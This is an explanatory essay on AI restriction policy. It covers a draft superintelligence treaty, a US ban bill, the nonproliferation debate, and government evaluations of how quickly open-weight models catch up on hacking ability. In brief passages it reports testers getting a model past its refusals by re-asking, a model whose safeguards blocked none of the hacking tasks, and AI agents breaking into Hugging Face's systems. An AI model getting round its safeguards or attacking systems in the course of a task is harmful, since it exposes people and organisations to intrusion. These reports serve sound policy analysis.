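The difference between 1 and 10 per cent of today's research effort matters a great deal for a treaty meant to last decades. If progress is roughly proportional to effort, methods would become 27 times more efficient in 30 years at 10 per cent, enough to make the limit on private clusters ineffective. At 1 per cent, they would improve by only about 40 per cent. The people who continued would also be the hardest to deter, and some would have a government's protection. Inspectors would have fewer violators to look for, but each would probably be harder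 to find than the average researcher today.

### A mathematician's paper

Suppose a mathematician who wants to help engineers design lighter bridges publishes a faster way to find the lowest point of a complicated function. Training an AI model is a similar problem, because the computer searches for the weights that give the smallest error. A reader tries the method on a language model and finds that it halves the cost of training.

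Research like the mathematician's could easily escape notice. The experiments in the original paper on AdamW, a widely used optimisation method on Barnett's list, took about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ calculations, which 16 H100s could perform in roughly 20 minutes. The mathematician might not use AI chips at all. She does not work for a declared organisation, so she would not have to register her plans or submit her paper for review. Even if she did, a reviewer might approve it, since, as Scher admits, it is hard to predict what research will lead to.

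Her method arguably becomes restricted once the reader has his result, because the draft's test is whether research materially advances AI towards superintelligence, regardless of the author's intent. She or the reader could ask the technical body for a ruling. Under the draft, each country would also set up a secure channel for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. That might keep the reader's finding quiet if he had told nobody else, but it could not recall her paper.

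The treaty would also restrict training runs above 10²² calculations to techniques on an approved list, so inspectors could keep an unapproved method out of large data centres. Anyone with 16 chips could still use it secretly.

If the technical body banned the method, the researcher who published it could not write a follow-up paper or teach it to engineers who only wanted to build bridges. The draft asks for penalties in proportion to the offence but does not promise immunity to people who report accidental discoveries, so a reader of her paper has a reason to say nothing. Both the researcher and the reader would need legal protection and a quick answer. Ron Fouchier did not get a quick answer when Dutch officials held up his finished paper on bird flu.

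### Foreign inspectors and countries that do not sign

The mathematician's case supports the objection that the boundary is too vague. Scher acknowledges in his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that benign and dangerous AI work can be hard to tell apart. The draft would let the technical body clarify the rules as problems arise. This is sensible for a field that changes quickly, but a scientist could spend years on a project that then becomes illegal.

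Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They expect the restrictions to be somewhat broad within AI but hope the harm to other fields would be negligible. That seems optimistic, because AI shares much of its mathematics with engineering and statistics. A rule covering only people who test methods on general-purpose models would exempt mathematicians, but it would also let them publish work that others could use to break the treaty.

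The monitoring would also produce a record of leading researchers, their jobs and their plans, which an authoritarian government could use to silence critics or decide whom to keep from travelling. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because whoever controlled the first superintelligence, perhaps fewer than ten people, could gain unrivalled power. This will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Anyone else would be accepting certain harm from surveillance for a doubtful benefit. Automated checks and limits on who sees the results would reduce that harm, but only if the governments most likely to abuse the records respected those limits.

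Some countries might refuse to sign. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the same book's website, argues that any government that understood the danger would want to join the treaty and help enforce it. It notes that even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, has not used them. But North Korea first left the treaty meant to keep it from building them, and a government that thought it could control superintelligence would have a strong reason to leave a ban and build it.

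The draft treaty therefore includes threats. Members would deny AI chips to countries outside the treaty and could impose sanctions on violators. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb a data centre. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. These measures suit large installations that satellites can see. They would do little against a few researchers with eight chips, and hardly any government would bomb a university to prevent it from publishing research.

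### The bill in Congress

No government appears to have endorsed the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues still say in the July 2026 version that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. The nearest proposal from elected officials is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

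The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. The department would have to work with the State Department to seek international agreements on a ban.

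The bill's sponsors and the press describe it as restricting AI systems rather than ideas. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that it would forbid people to develop, deploy, acquire or distribute superintelligence. If that description is right, the mathematician could still publish her theorem, and better methods would gradually make the 10²⁵ threshold less effective unless the department lowered it, which it could do each year.

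The bill's scope is unclear too. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A prosecutor could argue that some models already do. The bill would also ban models with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving people, modifying themselves or helping to design weapons of mass destruction, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

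President Trump opposes international control of AI. That week he told the United Nations that whoever wins the race to superintelligence "wins". Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards, a much narrower measure than a ban on research. The bill was still in committee in November. Sanders plans to revive it when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

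## The dispute over restriction and wide access

MIRI and Senator Sanders want to stop everyone from building superintelligence, but most of the public dispute about restriction is over a more familiar danger, that terrorists or criminals will use AI to attack power grids or make biological weapons. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that governments should keep capable models away from such people, much as they do with the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. Helen Toner replied that the models will spread anyway and that governments should use the time before they do to prepare defences. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that restriction makes a society easier to harm.

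### Treating AI like fissile material

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Toner, a former board member of OpenAI, considers their paper an unusually clear version of a common argument. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. AI is getting better at programming and scientific research.
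2. At some point it could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon.
3. Enough people want to do such things that some of them will try.
4. Existing defences could not reliably stop them, and one success might kill thousands or millions.
5. Governments must therefore prevent wide access to these models.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to track advanced chips, and companies to secure the weights of dangerous models and build in safeguards meant to stop the models from helping attackers. They deal separately with rivalry between great powers. Their measures do not directly restrict researchers, but a company can secure its weights only if it also vets the people who have access to them.

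Chips are the easiest of these to control. Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes denying advanced chips to countries that do not accept international checks on how they regulate AI. He points out that many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of dual-use nuclear equipment under international control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. But he admits that his proposals would be much less compelling if training methods improved significantly, and they are improving quickly.

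Toner's main objection is that the best model costs more to train each year, while the cost of matching any earlier model falls. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues report, a model that took $100 million of computing to train could be matched for less than $4 million three years later, even if chips got no cheaper. The level of ability a model needs to help someone make smallpox stays the same as better models appear. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

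Supporters of restriction can reply that defenders would always have better models than attackers. Toner thinks this would help in some cases, but a hospital with an excellent model still needs staff and money to repair its computers. A better reply is that even a temporary delay is valuable if one attack could kill millions. Toner agrees, and supports keeping new models private for months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent. She disagrees with Hendrycks and his co-authors mainly about whether governments should try to make the restriction permanent.

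### What to do before the models spread

Toner calls the time between the first sign of a dangerous ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In that time, governments could help power companies improve their security, check orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. She offers these only as a sketch, since she is not an expert in biosecurity or computer security. A year earlier, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had proposed adaptation as a complement to restriction in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They expected restriction to become less feasible as more developers built advanced models.

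The plan's obvious weakness is that there may not be enough time. Toner says she would not like our chances if several new threats arrived within a few years. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Her argument does not cover AI that escapes human control. She sees more use for chip controls when the aim is to limit how many developers can build the largest models.

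The delay also does little good if nobody uses it. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit, told The Next Web for *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. This is a serious objection to releasing dangerous models now and hoping that defenders adapt, but it also supports Toner's view that hospitals need to start adapting early.

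### Fewer suppliers and larger failures

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against restriction. Their premise is that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that even the best models are cheap by the standards of a state. Malicious developers can ignore licensing rules, so the rules mostly bind honest ones and leave fewer companies in the market. Many products then depend on the same few models, and a flaw in one model exposes every product built on it, much as a single worm could infect huge numbers of Windows computers in the 2000s. A country that has relied on restriction will also have few other defences if someone steals a model's weights. If only a few companies may build advanced models, only their staff can study them closely enough to find some of the dangers.

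Opponents of restriction would rather put defences where attacks do their damage than limit access to models. A bioterrorist with a model's advice still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so screening orders for dangerous material helps whatever the source of the advice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's research on bioweapons programmes supports this, although an AI tutor might teach some of the skill that a manual cannot. Opponents also argue that in computer security, tools that find flaws automatically have tended to favour defenders, who have better access to their own systems. For years, free programs have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and they became mainly defensive tools.

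Narayanan and Kapoor recommend promoting open models, but admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would therefore start with measures that help with or without superintelligence, such as warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, promote open models cautiously, and be ready to change course. This approach works only if signs of danger appear before many people have downloaded such models.

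Governments may also fail to build the defences. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US government has done little, that hospitals and schools are at real risk, and that restricting advanced models might help briefly. But they think restriction can gain a few months at most, and that a breakthrough in cheap training would do more damage to a country that had relied on restriction.

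Narayanan and Kapoor call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harm that has not yet happened, limits the freedom of people who would not cause that harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The June 2026 order and China's travel approvals both do all three. Narayanan and Kapoor also challenge supporters of restriction to say where they would stop, and whether they would limit the movement of AI researchers between countries, as China already does.

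### How far behind open models are

All three positions depend on how long an ability takes to spread. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model does not need to hire an engineer, steal a file or visit a laboratory. The best estimates of the lag come from *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Both define the lag as the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open one that performs about as well.

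| Abilities measured | Models or period | Open models' lag | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Published October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General | Since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | Released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months | AISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

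The two organisations use different tests, so the last two rows do not show that the gap in hacking has widened again. AISI gives a range because it used two kinds of test. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, matched a four-month-old American model on short tasks but only a seven-month-old one on long simulated attacks. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

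*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones that developers cannot prepare for. It found that the public tests may understate the open models' lag by almost a factor of two, so a measured lag of four months could really be nearly eight. However, some private tests may have run the open models through outside providers that made them perform worse.

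Open models are also cheap to run and hard to police. One long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with the American models it used for comparison, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but testers could usually get it to comply by asking again.

In August Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.3, held back the model's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch's broader index still puts it half a year behind, so one score is a poor guide to the overall gap. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's short delay with the trusted access that Anthropic and OpenAI require for their best hacking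 models. Z.ai could not publish the weights and also keep lasting checks on users.

### What Kimi K3 could and could not do

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the best-documented case of an open model trailing closed ones. UK AISI and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it in July 2026. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

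K3 once completed the simulated company-network attack described earlier. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the network was deliberately vulnerable and that the testers had given K3 a way in. AISI says such simulations also lack human defenders, so the result does not show that K3 could break into a well-protected company.

Kimi K3 did much worse at turning software flaws into working attacks. According to ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, K3 scored 32.2 per cent on a test called ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. The hardest goal was to make the target run any code the attacker chose. The American models managed this on 20 of 41 tasks and K3 on none. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 still beat GLM-5.2, and K3's safeguards did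 not block any of the hacking work.

These results give everyone in the dispute some support. Hendrycks and his allies can point out that the most dangerous skills had not yet spread. Toner can reply that K3 was better than the open models before it, so defenders should use the time they have before open models catch up. A few weeks later, GLM-5.3 came third on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own comparison, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

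### Learning from a rival's model, and letting models do research

The Decoder offers distillation as a possible reason for K3's uneven results. American companies train their public models to refuse hacking requests, so a rival model trained on those models' answers would learn much less about hacking than about ordinary programming. The uneven results do not prove distillation, because K3 might have had less practice at hacking. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 by letting it practise in controlled environments, which does not require a rival's answers.

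If distillation explains much of Chinese progress, controls on researchers target the wrong route. A laboratory in Beijing can send questions through intermediaries without hiring an American engineer or letting its own staff travel. It still needs capable people to choose the questions and train the model, but China already has many.

AI systems may also eventually replace some of the people governments are trying to control. The main evidence comes from the laboratories and is self-reported. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and published the results that December in *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. On average, they reported using Claude, the company's AI model, in about 60 per cent of their work and being about 50 per cent more productive because of it. More than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work. People are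 poor judges of their own productivity, and Anthropic sells the product they were rating. Models have also improved a great deal since then, so the figures are probably out of date.

If the 50 per cent figure were right, two-thirds of a research team could do as much with AI as the whole team had done without it. Persuading a third of a rival's researchers to leave would then achieve much less. The weights would also become more valuable to a thief. If a model acquired an experienced engineer's judgement about large training runs, anyone who copied its weights would get some of that judgement too, but would still need chips to use it.

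### If four months became eight

Firefox shows what defenders can do with a head start. Mozilla, which makes the browser, got early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change to both better models and the team's improved methods of directing them. At April's pace, four extra months would allow about 1,700 more fixes, if Firefox has that many bugs left to find. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla's security team wrote that it now believes defenders can win decisively. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reports that the number of software flaws disclosed jumped after Mythos appeared.

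But a fix protects users only after they install it, and until then attackers can use it to find the flaw. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model turned eight of them into working attacks without help. In October 2026 Epoch found that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, could do this with fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. It produced working attacks on six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. Extra time therefore helps most if organisations use it to install fixes as well as to find bugs.

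Suppose that a new closed model reveals weaknesses in the computers of 10,000 hospitals, and that each month 15 per cent of the hospitals still exposed repair theirs. If an open model with the same ability appears after four months, 5,220 hospitals are still exposed. If a restriction delays the open model until eight months have passed, another 2,495 hospitals have made repairs and 2,725 are still exposed. If one in twenty of the hospitals exposed when the open model appears then suffers an attack costing $2 million, the delay prevents about 125 attacks and saves about $250 million.

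Delaying an open model also makes harmless people wait. Suppose a million users cannot get the closed model, because it is too expensive or not offered where they live, and each loses $50 a month by using something worse until the open model arrives. Four more months cost them $200 million in total. If the delay's benefits are worth $250 million, that leaves a net gain of $50 million. All these figures are invented, and fairly small changes to them can reverse the result.

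| Change to the example | Attacks prevented | Savings | Cost to waiting users | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | $250m | $200m | $50m gain |
| 5% of exposed hospitals finish repairs each month | 76 | $151m | $200m | $49m loss |
| 40% finish each month | 56 | $113m | $200m | $87m loss |
| Each waiting user loses $80 a month | 125 | $250m | $320m | $70m loss |
| Each attack costs $10 million | 125 | $1,250m | $200m | $1,050m gain |
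| The restriction also bars the hospitals, and 7% finish each month | 19 more attacks | −$38m | $200m | $238m loss |

Delaying an open model helps most when about half of hospitals would still be exposed when it arrived. Hospitals that are very slow to protect themselves waste most of the extra time, and very fast ones have mostly finished before it starts. The possible damage matters even more than the hospitals' speed. A biological attack could cost far more than $10 million, so even a small chance of preventing one could justify a delay.

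In the last row, the restriction backfires because it takes the best repair tool away from the hospitals. After eight months without the closed model, 5,596 hospitals are exposed, which is more than after four months with it. A trusted access programme that leaves out small hospitals could have this effect. Supporters of open models reply that defenders need models they can run themselves. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026.

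The example holds only if the restriction works. If a developer in another country releases an equivalent open model on schedule, the hospitals gain nothing. Nobody has shown that any control on researchers has delayed open models by four months. The example also leaves out the research lost when governments stop people from working or travelling. Z.ai's two-week pause did not restrict any researcher. In the original example, two more weeks would protect about 400 hospitals and save about $41 million, but would cost waiting users about $25 million.

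### What governments say they want

In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House said it wanted to encourage open-weight models and export American chips, models and software to allies. Eleven months later, the Commerce Department cut those allies off from two of the best American models. It had already eased its controls on chip sales to China. The new White House process for reviewing models before release reportedly excludes open-weight models, even though their developers cannot withdraw them after release.

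Toner told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that American officials had never agreed on what their export controls were for, and that politicians could support almost anything that would hurt China without saying how they would know whether it had worked. Lawfare, an American website on law and security, carried a similar criticism of government reviews of new models, warning that a process with unknown standards and contested legal authority is unlikely to make anyone reliably safer.

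China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 called for countries to share AI knowledge and make the technology available on open-source terms. It also opposed using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to hold other countries back. Chinese companies have since published many of the best open models. But the government's travel approvals and its draft export rules of October 2026 work against the initiative's aim of sharing AI. The draft's effect on open models will depend on whether officials let companies keep publishing them.

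The European Union's AI Act of 2024 aims to promote the use of trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and it exempts systems built solely for scientific research. The EU's rules on dual-use exports have restricted scientists more in practice, as Ron Fouchier found. Europe also wants its businesses to adopt AI, but they mostly buy it from American companies, so the US government can interrupt this policy with a letter.

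AISI describes Britain's task as balancing the benefits of open models against security as they become more dangerous. It uses open weights in its own safety research, and the National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to strengthen their basic security and use AI for defence. This is close to Toner's position. But the plan relies on British defenders having the best closed models before attackers have open ones, and the June order showed that Washington can take those closed models away.
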